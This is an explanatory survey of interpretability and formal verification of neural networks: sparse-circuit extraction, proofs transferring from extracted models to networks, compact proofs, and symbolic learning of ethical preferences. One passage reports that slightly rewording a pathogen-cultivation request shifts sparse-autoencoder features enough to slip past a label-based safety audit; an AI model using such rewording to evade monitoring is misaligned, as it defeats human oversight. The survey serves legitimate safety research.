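Another approach is to train a network to be easier to interpret. In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, keeping only the largest entries in each weight matrix after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

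They then looked for circuits for 20 simple tasks, each requiring the model to choose between two continuations of a piece of code. The nodes of these circuits are single neurons or single channels that carry information between layers, and each edge is one nonzero weight. To test whether a node matters, they fixed its activation at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in an ordinary model with the same overall performance. Removing just the circuit from a sparse model made it much worse at the task.

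One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, determines whether a string in the code should end with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. Ten layers later, an attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and another checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. Unlike the four-line bracket program, this circuit does not correct for the length of the text. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted two errors. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should make the model close a simple list with two brackets, and a very long nested list should dilute the average so much that the model closes it with only one.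 The full model made both errors.

A tree or automaton fitted to the model's outputs on short, ordinary lists would probably have described a correct bracket counter. Because the researchers knew that the model takes an average, they could work out which unusual inputs to try.

The circuits explain only a small part of what their components do. The four main components of the quotation mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses 9. The six channels of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network. The other connections may matter when the model processes different text, so a statement proved about the circuit alone might not hold for the whole model. Each circuit took a researcher about a day to interpret, and the team chose these three circuits because they looked simple.

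Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both in training and in use. Setting more of a model's weights to zero without changing the total number of weights made its circuits smaller but the model less capable. Enlarging a model without changing the number of nonzero weights made its circuits smaller and the model more capable, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

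They also tried to explain an ordinary model by training a sparse one together with "bridges", which translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to output a single quotation mark. They suggest building sparse models for narrow but important behaviours, such as deception or refusal. But they have so far tried the bridges on only two coding tasks, and the effect was weaker in the second.

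### From a circuit to a checked program

Gao and colleagues described their circuits in words and diagrams, which a verifier cannot use. In January 2026, a developer with the username nsomani announced a project to turn such circuits into programs automatically. The post, *Show HN* (2026), appeared on Hacker News, an online forum for programmers. The method, called Symbolic Circuit Distillation, has four steps:

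1. Take a pruned circuit, such as the one for quotation marks.
2. Train a small ReLU network to give exactly the same output as the circuit on every input in a limited set, typically sequences of 5 to 10 tokens from a small vocabulary.
3. Generate candidate Python programs from templates such as counters, switches and threshold detectors.
4. Use a solver to prove that a candidate agrees with the ReLU network on every input in the set, or to find an input on which they differ.

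The limited set can still be large. With ten possible tokens, there are 100,000 sequences of length 5 and ten billion of length 10.

According to nsomani, the method works for the quotation mark and bracket circuits. It is limited to very small circuits and uses handwritten templates. Checking only short sequences is a particular problem for the bracket circuit, which fails on very long lists. A program that counts brackets correctly might match the circuit on every sequence of ten tokens and still differ from it on a list of a hundred numbers. The solver's proof would be valid but would not cover the lists on which the model makes mistakes.

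### Small models and exact tasks

The largest model for which researchers have recovered a complete program appears to be one of Huang and colleagues' transformers. It has four layers, four heads per layer and 256 numbers at each position. Its layers contain about three million weights, and many language models are at least a thousand times larger. Its three-line program, which finds the most frequent token, is also one of the simplest.

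Huang and colleagues doubt that a short program could describe a whole language model, because its training text covers so many subjects, from grammar to facts about the world. They think it more plausible that language models contain small programs for particular tasks. The induction heads found in these models support this idea, but the researchers have not tried to extract programs from them.

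Some methods recover only part of a network's program. *SymTorch* (2026) presents software that fits formulas to single components inside a network. Its developers replaced some layers of a language model with such formulas, which made the model faster but less accurate. The rest of the model remained a neural network, so a verifier would have to analyze both formulas and weights.

All the complete programs are for tasks with exact definitions, such as addition, sorting and bracket matching. Programmers already know how to write programs for these tasks, so the researchers could recognise a correct result. A program extracted from a network that had learned to recognise unfair treatment would be much harder to judge, because there is no agreed program to compare it with.

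The concepts a network uses may not divide into discrete parts. MIPS failed on networks that computed with continuous values. In the sparse models, some signals carry information in their strength as well as in whether they are on or off, and some concepts are spread over several nodes that also do other work. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little of this sharing may help the network, in which case training would tend to preserve it. They also say that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture. If a language model represents moral concepts in this way, a short program could only approximate them.

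## When a proof about the extracted model holds for the network

An extracted model usually only approximates its network. A theorem about the model holds for the network only where the two agree or differ too little to affect the theorem's conclusion. Suppose someone extracts a decision tree from a car's braking network and proves that the tree brakes for every pedestrian. If the network outputs "continue" for an image of a pedestrian where the tree outputs "brake", the car may fail to brake for that pedestrian despite the proof.

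### The transfer condition

Let N(x) be the network's output for an input x and M(x) the extracted model's output, both of them numbers. The requirement is that the output must be at least t for every input in some domain D. A proof about the model carries over to the network if two conditions hold for every x in D:

- |N(x) − M(x)| ≤ e
- M(x) ≥ t + e

The argument takes two lines:

If the outputs of the network N and the extracted model M differ by at most e on an input x, then N(x) ≥ M(x) − e. So if M(x) ≥ t + e, then N(x) ≥ t.

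Suppose the heater turns off when the output of the thermostat's network is at least 0.5. A formula extracted from the network gives at least 0.8 at every temperature from 23 to 60 degrees. If the network never differs from the formula by more than 0.2 in that range, its output is at least 0.6 and the heater is off. If the difference can reach 0.4, the output might be as low as 0.4. The proof then doesn't apply to the network, although the network may still meet the requirement.

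A network that selects the highest-scoring of several answers needs a wider margin. The right answer must lead by more than 2e in the model, because the model may overstate the right answer's score by e and understate a wrong answer's score by e. Trees and automata that output only decisions have no scores to provide a margin, so they must agree exactly with the network on D.

If a system acts repeatedly, D must include every state it can reach. Suppose a tree and a network select the same action in every state the tree can reach. They will go through the same states if they start from the same state in the same environment, so a proof about the tree's behaviour also holds for the network. A single disagreement breaks this argument, because it may lead the network into states that nobody has checked.

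### What agreement on a sample shows

Fidelity is usually estimated from a sample, and a sample can't establish that a condition holds for every input. Suppose a tree agrees with its network on all of 10,000 randomly chosen inputs. If the true rate of disagreement is p, the probability of seeing no disagreement is (1 − p)^10,000. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003, so the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.03%. At that rate, a machine that makes 1,000 decisions a day could still depart from the verified tree about twice a week.

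Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million inputs with no disagreement between the extracted model and the network. The limit also applies only to inputs from the same source as the sample. If an emergency accounts for one input in 100,000, about nine in ten samples of 10,000 inputs contain no example of it. The result gives no protection against someone who deliberately searches for inputs on which the model and the network differ.

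Huang and colleagues set a much lower standard for the programs they extract from transformers. They call a program "causally faithful" at a 90% match, which allows 100,000 mismatches in a million. That standard is reasonable for learning roughly which algorithm a transformer follows, but a proof about the program would not carry over to the transformer.

Agreement measured on a sample can be enough when the requirement is statistical. If the extracted model is right on 99.9% of inputs from some source and disagrees with the network on at most 0.03% of them, the network is right on at least 99.87%.

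### Using the extracted model instead of the network

Developers can run the extracted model instead of the network. The proof then covers the system in use, as it does when a VIPER tree controls the Pong paddle. The extracted model still has to do the job well, but it does not have to behave as the network did.

Replacing the network with the extracted model loses whatever the network can do that the extracted model can't. VIPER's tree for the simulated running robot earned about 4% less reward than the network, which many developers might accept. Nobody has extracted a program that could replace a whole language model.

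### Proving agreement on a limited domain

If the network has to stay, a solver can try to prove that it agrees with the extracted model on a limited set of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, do this for circuits in image classifiers. They give the full network and a copy of the circuit the same input, and hold every component outside the circuit at a fixed value. A verifier, α,β-CROWN, then checks that the outputs stay close:

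‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z

Here f_G is the full network, f_C is the circuit, Z is a set of small regions around chosen images, and δ is the permitted difference, which corresponds to e. Hadad and colleagues report that even extremely small changes to the images broke the agreement between the network and circuits found by ordinary sampling methods.

The fixed values are somewhat arbitrary, so the paper also defines a test that varies them. The circuit's output on each chosen image must stay close to the network's for all values that inputs in Z could give the components outside the circuit.

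Two different circuits can both match the network exactly. Hadad and colleagues give the example of a toy network with two inputs, each 0 or 1, and six components. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of components output 1, and its output always equals the second input. One component copies the second input and reproduces the network's output by itself. So does a pair of other components, one of which copies the first input while the other outputs 1 when the inputs differ. Both circuits are right on all four possible inputs, but they suggest different explanations of how the network works. If a circuit is proved equivalent to the network, any requirement about outputs that holds for the circuit also holds for the network, but the proof can't show which explanation is correct.

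A readable program is usually several approximations away from the network. In Symbolic Circuit Distillation, for instance, a small ReLU network and a circuit stand between the Python program and the language model. Each approximation needs its own error bound. If the program differs from the small network by at most e₁, the small network from the circuit by at most e₂, and the circuit from the language model by at most e₃, the program can differ from the language model by up to e₁ + e₂ + e₃. This bound holds only for inputs that all three comparisons cover.

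### Compact proofs about the original weights

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) prove a property of the original network and use the interpretation only to shorten the proof. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. This task has 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, which is few enough to try them all. The transformers' true accuracy averaged 99.92%.

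The researchers then worked out how the transformers do the task. Attention gives each number about 3.4 times the weight of a number one smaller, and copies the numbers it attends to into the output. With the input 10, 12, 40, 38, the number 40 gets about twelve times the weight of 38 and about 92% of all the attention.

Each proof combines a program with a theorem. The program uses a transformer's weights to calculate a lower bound on its accuracy. The researchers prove the theorem once, and it establishes that the bound is valid for any weights. A wrong interpretation of the network can therefore make the bound too low to be useful, but the bound will still be valid.

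Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and measured the length of each proof by how much arithmetic the program performs. This table shows four of the strategies, with averages over the 151 transformers.

| Strategy | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check only simplified inputs | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.31% |
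| Bound parts of the transformer separately, with a correction for shared inputs | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| Do the same without the correction | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 34.9% |

The second strategy relies on attention calculating a weighted average. For example, the transformer is right on the input 17, 5, 40, 23 if it is right on every sequence that ends in 23, has 40 as its largest number, and contains at most one other number, either 17 or 5. The program therefore needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers, assuming the worst-case order.

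The shorter proofs also use the finding that attention favours larger numbers. The program sets whatever the interpretation leaves unexplained to the values that would lower accuracy the most.

Bounding the parts separately can make the combined bound far too pessimistic. Suppose two parts of a network depend on the same number y, which is either 0 or 10. One part adds y to a score and the other subtracts it, so together they always contribute zero. Taken separately, their worst cases are 0 and −10, which add up to −10, even though they require different values of y. The correction moves the average effect of y from the second part into the first, where the two effects cancel. In the transformers, it doubled the guaranteed accuracy with about the same amount of arithmetic.

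Even the 95.31% guarantee allows errors on about 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, while the transformers got about 13,000 wrong. The difference comes from what the interpretation leaves out. Proofs of the same length gave better guarantees for transformers whose attention followed the simple pattern more closely.

Gross and colleagues identify compounding errors as the main obstacle. Replacing the whole attention calculation with its simple pattern leaves only a small error. But the calculation is a product of several matrices, and if the program simplifies each matrix separately and assumes the leftover errors combine in the worst possible way, the error bound becomes orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which makes the guarantee worthless. Similarly, a thousand unexplained effects of size 0.01 could add up to 10 if they all had the same sign, but with random signs they would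 typically add up to about 0.3. A proof has to allow for 10 unless someone can show why the effects cancel, and Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation for the cancellation.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, by Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), applies the transfer condition to one input at a time. They trained 100 networks with one hidden layer to combine two rearrangements of five objects into the single rearrangement that has the same effect. There are 120 rearrangements, which make 14,400 pairs. The researchers used their interpretation to build an idealised version of each network. For each pair, they calculated the right answer's lead in the idealised network and the most that the real network could reduce it. If the lead was larger than the maximum reduction, the real network had to be right on that pair.

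The idealised network is so symmetrical that running it once gives its lead for every pair. The whole check took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 networks, but guaranteed nothing for about half of all the networks. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of these networks did not work as the interpretation described. Guaranteed accuracy averaged 91.7% among the 55 networks without the deviations they identified.

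The researchers also turned an older interpretation of such networks into a proof, which guaranteed 0% every time. Earlier experiments, which altered the networks' internal values and recorded the effect on the output, had not revealed the gaps in that interpretation. When Wu and colleagues repeated these experiments on a network for which the older interpretation could not be true, the results still supported it. But the researchers consider a guarantee of 0% weak evidence against an interpretation, because a needlessly pessimistic proof would also give 0%.

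Some networks in this research contain ReLU layers, which earlier interpretations often left unexplained. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains what such a layer does in networks that add numbers and keep only the remainder after division. The layer approximates an integral by a sum, and a formal proof supports this account. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs more generally for grading explanations found by other methods.

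So far, compact proofs have covered only networks that researchers can test on every input, so the proofs have given no assurance that testing could not provide. They would become valuable for networks with too many inputs to test, but the transformers that Gross and colleagues studied had only one layer, no feed-forward part and no layer normalisation.

### Axioms for an interpretation

A requirement may concern how a network reaches its answer as well as the answer itself. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, set out conditions under which an interpretation describes a network's intermediate steps correctly. One function translates the network's activations into symbols, and another translates symbols back into activations. Each of the following axioms must hold for at least a share 1 − ε of inputs:

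- **Prefix equivalence:** if the network and the interpretation both run from the start to the same step, they arrive at the same symbols.
- **Component equivalence:** if one step of the interpretation starts from the network's own intermediate result, it arrives at the same symbols as the network's next step.
- **Prefix replaceability:** if the interpretation replaces all the network's steps up to some point, the final output stays the same.
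- **Component replaceability:** if the interpretation replaces a single step of the network, the final output stays the same.

The axioms about prefixes are necessary because errors can build up. If each of ten steps is wrong on 5% of inputs, the whole sequence could be wrong on up to half of the inputs.

Palumbo and colleagues tested the axioms on a two-layer transformer that solves 2-SAT puzzles. These resemble the logical puzzles used to test verifiers, but each clause has only two terms, such as "a or b" or "not a or c". Each puzzle has ten clauses and up to five variables, so there are at most 32 ways to assign true or false to the variables. The transformer was right on 99.76% of test puzzles. According to the interpretation, its first layer sorts the input into clauses. In the second layer, 34 units each respond to puzzles that particular assignments would solve, and the transformer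 answers "satisfiable" if any of these units is active.

The symbols for the first layer matched on every test puzzle, apart from the order of the two terms in a clause. Because the researchers tested about 80,000 puzzles, they could conclude only that ε was at most 0.0000374 with 95% confidence. Replacing the first layer with the interpretation changed the final answer more often, in up to 4.2% of cases.

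The researchers compared two descriptions of the 34 units. The simpler one gives each unit a list of choices and predicts that the unit is active if any of them solves the puzzle. The other uses a decision tree for each unit. The table shows upper limits at 95% confidence.

| Description of the units | Puzzles with at least one unit wrong | Puzzles with a different final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of choices | 30.9% | 0.29% |
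| Decision trees | 18.2% | 1.28% |

The simpler description reproduces the transformer's answers better but its internal states worse, so someone who compared only the answers would choose the less accurate account of the reasoning. A proof based on that account could be wrong about how the transformer reasons, for instance about whether it considers the risk to people before the cost, even though the outputs almost always agree.

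The results also depend on how the analyst turns activations into symbols. Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to an existing interpretation of a transformer that adds numbers modulo 113. The interpretation matched perfectly when they treated intermediate values with the same later effects as equal, but one step never matched when they rounded its values to one decimal place.

All these results are estimates from samples, so satisfying the axioms does not meet the transfer condition. The addition task has only 113², or 12,769, pairs of numbers, and checking every pair would have replaced the estimate with a proof. A proof for larger tasks would need a solver.

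### What researchers have proved about language models

A language model's activations are hard to interpret directly, so researchers often train a more readable network to stand in for part of a layer. One type, the sparse autoencoder, reproduces the layer's activations, and another, the transcoder, reproduces the output of its feed-forward part. In both, only a few features are active at a time, and researchers label each feature by the texts that activate it.

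Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that small changes in wording can change which features are active. In one example, the strongest features for a request concerned cultivating a pathogen, but after a slight rewording that kept the meaning, the strongest features concerned workplace culture. A safety auditor who relied on the feature labels would block the original request and allow the reworded one.

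The researchers measured how many of the 20 strongest features remain after such changes. In the worst layer of an autoencoder for GPT-2, roughly 8 or 9 remained after one word was replaced with a synonym, and about 2 after the whole sentence was rephrased. For an autoencoder for the newer model Gemma 2 2B, the numbers were about 15 and 10, respectively. Some of this change may be correct, since the language model itself may process the two sentences differently.

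To separate the two causes, Ladner and Althoff calculated guaranteed limits on the difference between GPT-2 and its stand-ins. For each layer, they took the activations produced by variants of a sentence, enclosed them in a continuous region, and used a verifier to bound the largest error anywhere in that region. In layer 1, the autoencoder typically differed from GPT-2 by less than 1 in each activation value, but rewording a sentence can shift GPT-2's own activations by about as much. In later layers, both the guaranteed limits and the errors found by deliberate searches grew, so the verifier's imprecision doesn't fully explain the increase. Ladner and Althoff think the errors there are arguably too large for meaningful interpretation.

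Retraining the autoencoder for layer 6 with verification in mind lowered the guaranteed limit by about 90%. Even then, the verifier could prove for only 2 or 3 of the 20 strongest features that they would stay active under rewording. This is partly due to GPT-2 itself, because replacing a single word with a synonym changed its next-token prediction in 21% of cases.

As far as Ladner and Althoff know, these are the first formal guarantees for mechanistic interpretability of large language models. The guarantees cover one layer at a time, because verifiers can't yet handle the whole model. The regions enclose the activations that the researchers observed, but other sentences with the same meaning might produce activations outside them.

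The results therefore place no limit on what GPT-2 writes. To establish a limit, a verifier would have to track each error through the remaining layers. If a stand-in changed one layer's activations by 0.01 and each of the next eleven layers could double the difference, the difference could exceed 20 by the last layer.

### The dispute over provable safety

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that formal proof could make even very powerful AI systems safe. Under their proposal, a network would first learn to do a task, and automated tools would then extract the learned algorithm into a program, with a proof that the program meets its specification. Finding the proof might require a very capable AI system, but a simple program could check it. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a broader framework with three parts: a model of the world, a safety specification, and a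 verifier that proves that the AI system satisfies the specification in that model. The AI system could remain a neural network.

Tegmark also co-wrote *Opening the AI black box*, which says many people consider formal verification of powerful AI unattainable because neural networks seem too messy to verify and too hard and labour-intensive to convert into verifiable code. The paper presents its automatic extraction method, MIPS, as a small step towards countering this pessimism.

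MIPS shows that people can sometimes automate the conversion, but the compact proofs suggest a difficulty that automation may not remove, because better tools can find a short proof only if one exists. If the small errors in a network cancel for no reason that anyone can state briefly, every proof about its weights may be either very long or very weak. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for guarantees about typical errors instead of worst-case errors, which would give up the certainty that makes proofs attractive. Replacing the network with a program avoids the problem, but the program then has to do everything people want from the network.

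Andrew Dickson and other critics argued in 2024 that the main bottleneck is the world models and specifications. To prove that a machine will not harm anyone, its developers need a description of the world detailed enough to predict harm, which might have to include human bodies and behaviour. The objection is weaker when a requirement concerns only computation, for example that a program never opens another user's files.

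The 2026 results on circuits and on GPT-2 do not answer this objection, because they concern the difference between a network and its explanation.

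## How learned ethical preferences are put into symbolic form

Some learning programs produce rules that the machine runs directly, which avoids the risk that a model extracted from a network will misrepresent it. Others learn how much weight to give named values, or learn principles written in plain English. Language models mostly store whatever they have learned about ethics in network weights.

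The table compares five forms, using the example of a care robot that must decide whether to notify the doctor when a patient refuses medicine.

| Form | Example | What a reader still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | notify if this prevents harm of at least 2 | how the robot scores harm |
| Temporal-logic formula | always, if the patient misses a dose, the doctor eventually finds out | how the robot detects a missed dose |
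| Weighted values | 0.7 × safety + 0.3 × autonomy | how the robot measures safety and autonomy |
| English principles | "respect the patient's wishes" | what the words cover, and which principle wins in a conflict |
| Reward model | millions or billions of network weights | almost everything |

The higher-ranked forms let a reader work out more of the robot's decisions. English principles are the easiest to read, but they rank fourth because two people can read the same sentence and expect different decisions.

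Rossi and Mattei (2018), in *Building Ethically Bounded AI*, describe another readable form, the conditional preference network. It consists of statements such as "if the car is a convertible, prefer red", and researchers have used it to represent ethical priorities as well as personal tastes. A program can measure how far a user's preferences depart from the ethical priorities and suggest a different choice if the difference is too large.

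### Rules from example dilemmas

Anderson and Anderson (2014) explain in *GenEth* how the program that Charisi and colleagues mention learns its rules. An ethicist describes a dilemma with two possible actions, names the ethically relevant features, scores each action on each feature, and decides which action is right. GenEth then subtracts the wrong action's scores from the right action's.

One dilemma is whether a car should take control from its driver. In one case, the driver drifts in and out of the lane with nothing ahead, and the ethicist decides that the car should take over. Taking control scores 1 for staying in lane and −1 for respecting the driver's autonomy. Leaving the driver in control reverses these scores. Subtracting the second pair of scores from the first gives 2 for staying in lane and −2 for autonomy.

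GenEth learns by inductive logic programming, a method that searches for logical rules that accept all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Each case supplies one of each, because GenEth also enters it with the two actions reversed. The search works as follows:

1. Start with a clause that accepts every case, with the minimum for each difference set as low as possible.
2. Raise the minimums until the clause accepts no negative example.
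3. If the clause now rejects some positive examples, add another clause for them and raise its minimums in the same way.
4. Stop when the clauses together accept every positive example and no negative one.

In the first driving case, the driver steers around an object into a clear lane, and the car should not interfere. GenEth learned the rule "autonomy at least −1" from this case alone. The case of the drifting driver did not fit that rule, so GenEth changed it to "staying in lane at least −1 and autonomy at least −1, or staying in lane at least 1". After six cases, the principle had five clauses. Each clause traces back to specific cases, which the machine can cite to justify a decision.

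People can find faults in the principle by reading it. Under one clause, an action is preferable if it does better at staying in lane by at least 1, whatever the other differences are. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a pedestrian, and the car would stay in the lane and hit the pedestrian if it took control. That clause favours taking control, while another clause, about preventing harm, favours leaving the driver alone. The principle therefore ranks each action above the other and provides no way to choose between them. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases do not cover everything a driving system should do, and expect more cases to refine the principle.

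An ethical Turing test of 28 questions in four domains compared GenEth's principles with the judgments of five ethicists. Of the ethicists' 140 answers, 123 (88%) matched the program's, and most of the ethicists agreed with the program in every dilemma. However, 60% of the questions were cases GenEth had learned from, and one of the ethicists worked on the project and agreed with every answer. The other four agreed with the program 85% of the time.

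### Two rules that fit the same cases

A few cases can leave important decisions open. Suppose an ethicist gives the care robot's designers three cases. Each number is the score for notifying the doctor minus the score for respecting the refusal.

| Situation | Harm prevented | Benefit | Autonomy | Right action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing the heart tablets is dangerous, and the patient has not asked for secrecy | 2 | 0 | −1 | notify |
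| Missing the vitamins is harmless, and the patient has asked the robot not to tell the doctor | 0 | 1 | −2 | respect the refusal |
| Missing the painkillers does some harm, and the patient has asked the robot not to tell the doctor | 1 | 0 | −2 | respect the refusal |

Two rules for when to notify the doctor fit all three cases:

- **Rule A:** harm prevented is at least 2.
- **Rule B:** harm prevented is at least 1 and autonomy is at least −1.

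Suppose a patient refuses the heart tablets and asks the robot not to tell the doctor. The differences are (2, 0, −2). Under rule A the robot notifies the doctor, and under rule B it respects the refusal, but the three cases don't show which rule is right.

The rule "autonomy at least −1" ignores harm but still fits the three cases as written. GenEth would reject it because it also accepts reversed examples. Reversing the first case gives (−2, 0, 1), which the rule accepts, so under the rule, notifying and respecting the refusal would each be preferable to the other. Rules A and B both reject the reversed examples. In GenEth, either rule would be one clause of a principle, and another clause would cover when to respect the refusal.

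Anderson, Anderson and Armen report that MedEthEx, a medical forerunner of GenEth, needed only four training cases to learn a principle that gave answers for the rest of the 18 possible combinations of three duties. Another principle might fit the same four cases but give a different answer for one of the other combinations.

### Norms from observed behaviour

People often follow norms they would find hard to score. In *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) infer such norms from demonstrations and write them in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G φ means φ is true now and at every later step, and F φ means φ is true now or at some later step. The care robot's norm from the first table would be G(missed dose → F doctor informed).

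The program gives each candidate formula a violation cost, which is the smallest number of time steps whose removal from a demonstration would make the formula true. Later steps count for less. Before this discount, the formula "always be quiet" has a violation cost of 2 if a robot makes a noise in two steps out of ten. The program searches for short formulas that the demonstrator violates much less than an agent acting at random would. This comparison excludes formulas that are true whatever the agent does.

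Kasenberg and Scheutz tried the method on two toy problems, neither involving ethics, with three demonstrations of ten steps each. In the first, an agent keeps trying to bring about a good state but succeeds only 1% of the time. The intended norm is that the state should always be good. A version of the program that considered only what happened found the formula for this norm in 2 of 20 runs and returned a formula that nothing can satisfy in the other 18. A version that also considered the agent's choice of actions found the right formula in all 20. The distinction between outcomes and choices also matters in ethics, since an observer should not conclude from a failed rescue that the rescuer didn't care.

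The second problem involved a robot vacuum cleaner whose intended norm was to keep vacuuming until the room was clean. In every run, the program instead returned two simpler formulas, that the room is always clean and that it is always eventually clean. Kasenberg and Scheutz consider these simpler formulas arguably better because they lead to the same behaviour. In a different room, however, formulas that agree on the demonstrations could lead to different behaviour, as rules A and B do for a new patient.

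The slower version took about nine hours on the vacuum cleaner problem, which has only 77 states. It also needs a complete description of how actions change the world. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest that a learner could give the demonstrator new problems instead of only watching. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) explores the related idea of asking questions that distinguish between candidate formulas.

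### Weights for named values

People may share the same values but rank them differently. In *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) try to learn both what each value means in a given setting and how much weight each agent gives it. They start from a list of value names that people have already agreed on.

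One of their simulations has a firefighter who can take five actions, such as evacuating people or preparing equipment, in 400 possible situations. The two values are professionalism, which means following good firefighting practice, and proximity, which means saving as many lives as possible even at great risk. The learning has two stages:

1. For each value, the program receives 10,000 pairs of action sequences and how much better one sequence in each pair serves the value. It trains a neural network to score actions accordingly.
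2. For each agent, the program adjusts the weights of the two values until the behaviour they lead to matches the agent's own.

The recovered weights were within 0.002 of the true ones on average. For an agent that gave professionalism a weight of 0.6 and proximity 0.4, the program found 0.601 and 0.401. It also correctly predicted, more than 99% of the time, which of two random action sequences an agent would prefer. In a second simulation, of drivers choosing routes through part of Shanghai's road network, the learned meanings of sustainability, comfort and efficiency reproduced every preference tested.

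The conditions were favourable because all the agents were simulated and chose by the same kind of weighted sum that the program searched for. In the second stage, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also used each agent's complete policy instead of a sample of its behaviour. With people, the program would have only some of their choices to learn from, and those might not follow a weighted sum.

The weights are readable, but a neural network with three hidden layers still defines professionalism. Proving that the firefighter never enters a burning building without equipment would require analysing that network as well as the weights.

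Interpreting the weights also requires knowing the units in which each value is scored. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give the example of a traveller who weights efficiency twice as heavily as sustainability. The first route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the second scores −2.1 and −1.2. The weighted totals are −5.6 and −5.4, so the traveller prefers the second route although it is less efficient. If a different unit halved the sustainability scores, the totals would be −4.6 and −4.8, and the same weights would favour the first route.

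Anderson and Anderson reject weighted sums because they proved in earlier work that such sums cannot capture how duties interact. For example, under rule A the robot respects the refusal at (1, 0, −1) but notifies the doctor at (2, 0, −2). Rule B reverses both choices. Doubling every difference doubles a weighted sum but never changes its sign, so no weights can reproduce either rule.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues object that principles learned with the Andersons' method may not correspond to actual human values, and that the method assumes everyone has the same preferences.

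### Principles in plain English

Developers can train a language model with a "constitution", a list of principles in ordinary language. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reverse this process by looking for principles that explain preferences people have already expressed. The data are pairs of answers from language models, with a record of which answer people preferred.

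In this method, a language model reads each pair and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The method groups nearly identical principles and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies each remaining principle to the data, and the method keeps those that predict the most choices correctly. To test the result, Findeis and colleagues give the final list to a language model and measure how often the model reproduces people's choices.

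Language models already agree with most people's preferences, so a model could score well without help from the principles. Findeis and colleagues therefore also reversed all the choices in AlpacaEval, a dataset of 648 pairs. They extracted principles from 65 pairs and tested them on 65 others. GPT-4o agreed with the reversed choices 66% of the time with the principles and 27% without them. With 324 pairs for extraction and 324 for testing, the figures were 61% and 34%. The principles clearly carried information about the preferences, though random guessing would have matched half the choices. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, did no better than guessing even with the same principles.

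The method can also expose preferences that nobody intended to teach. In two other datasets, a principle favouring overly long answers applied to almost every pair and predicted about 57% of the choices. Findeis and colleagues warn that such a principle may not be why anyone made their choice, and that several lists of principles may explain the same data equally well.

A list of principles is not always enough to make a decision, because someone also has to decide what happens when two principles conflict, such as respecting a patient's wishes and protecting the patient from harm. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured how much this missing step matters in three datasets, using six language models or combinations of models.

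Two procedures applied the same list of principles. In one, a language model read the whole list and chose an answer. In the other, each principle counted as one vote and the majority won. The procedures chose the same answer only 73% of the time. The language model matched people's choices 64.5% of the time, and the majority vote matched them 60.7% of the time.

The meaning of a principle also depended on which model interpreted it. When two different models both considered a principle relevant to a pair of answers, they agreed 73% of the time on which answer it favoured. Agreement within one model was about 81%, so some inconsistency remained even when the model stayed the same.

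Rewriting vague principles and discarding weak ones raised agreement between the two procedures to 78%. Majority voting then matched people's choices about as often as the language model did, at around 65%. Majority voting is an exact rule, so a verifier can analyse it. Small decision trees that combined the votes also performed about as well as the language model. But a language model still decides which answer each principle favours, so a proof about the voting rule or the tree would have to take those votes as given.

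### Moral preferences inside a model

If a language model follows ethical rules internally, researchers might find them in its activations. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* (Dasdan, Shah and colleagues, 2026) examines which neurons were active while a small language model answered 54 moral prompts. The study used Transluce, a tool that ranks active neurons and attaches an AI-generated description to each.

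About 5% of the listed neurons had descriptions related to ethics. In prompts about trolley problems, the highest of these typically ranked third, compared with ninth in the other prompts. Many other prominent descriptions reflected the prompt's setting, such as the lever in a trolley problem. Dasdan and colleagues did not change any activations, so they cannot say whether the ethics-related neurons influenced the answers. They also caution that a small share of such neurons does not mean ethics plays a small role.

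The model's answers do not appear to follow a simple rule either. All 31 trolley prompts set five lives against one and varied only the switching mechanism or the people involved. The model recommended intervening in 19, recommended against it in one, and gave no definite recommendation in 11. Always saving the greater number would have produced the same answer every time. However, the researchers kept only one answer per prompt, so chance may explain some of the variation.

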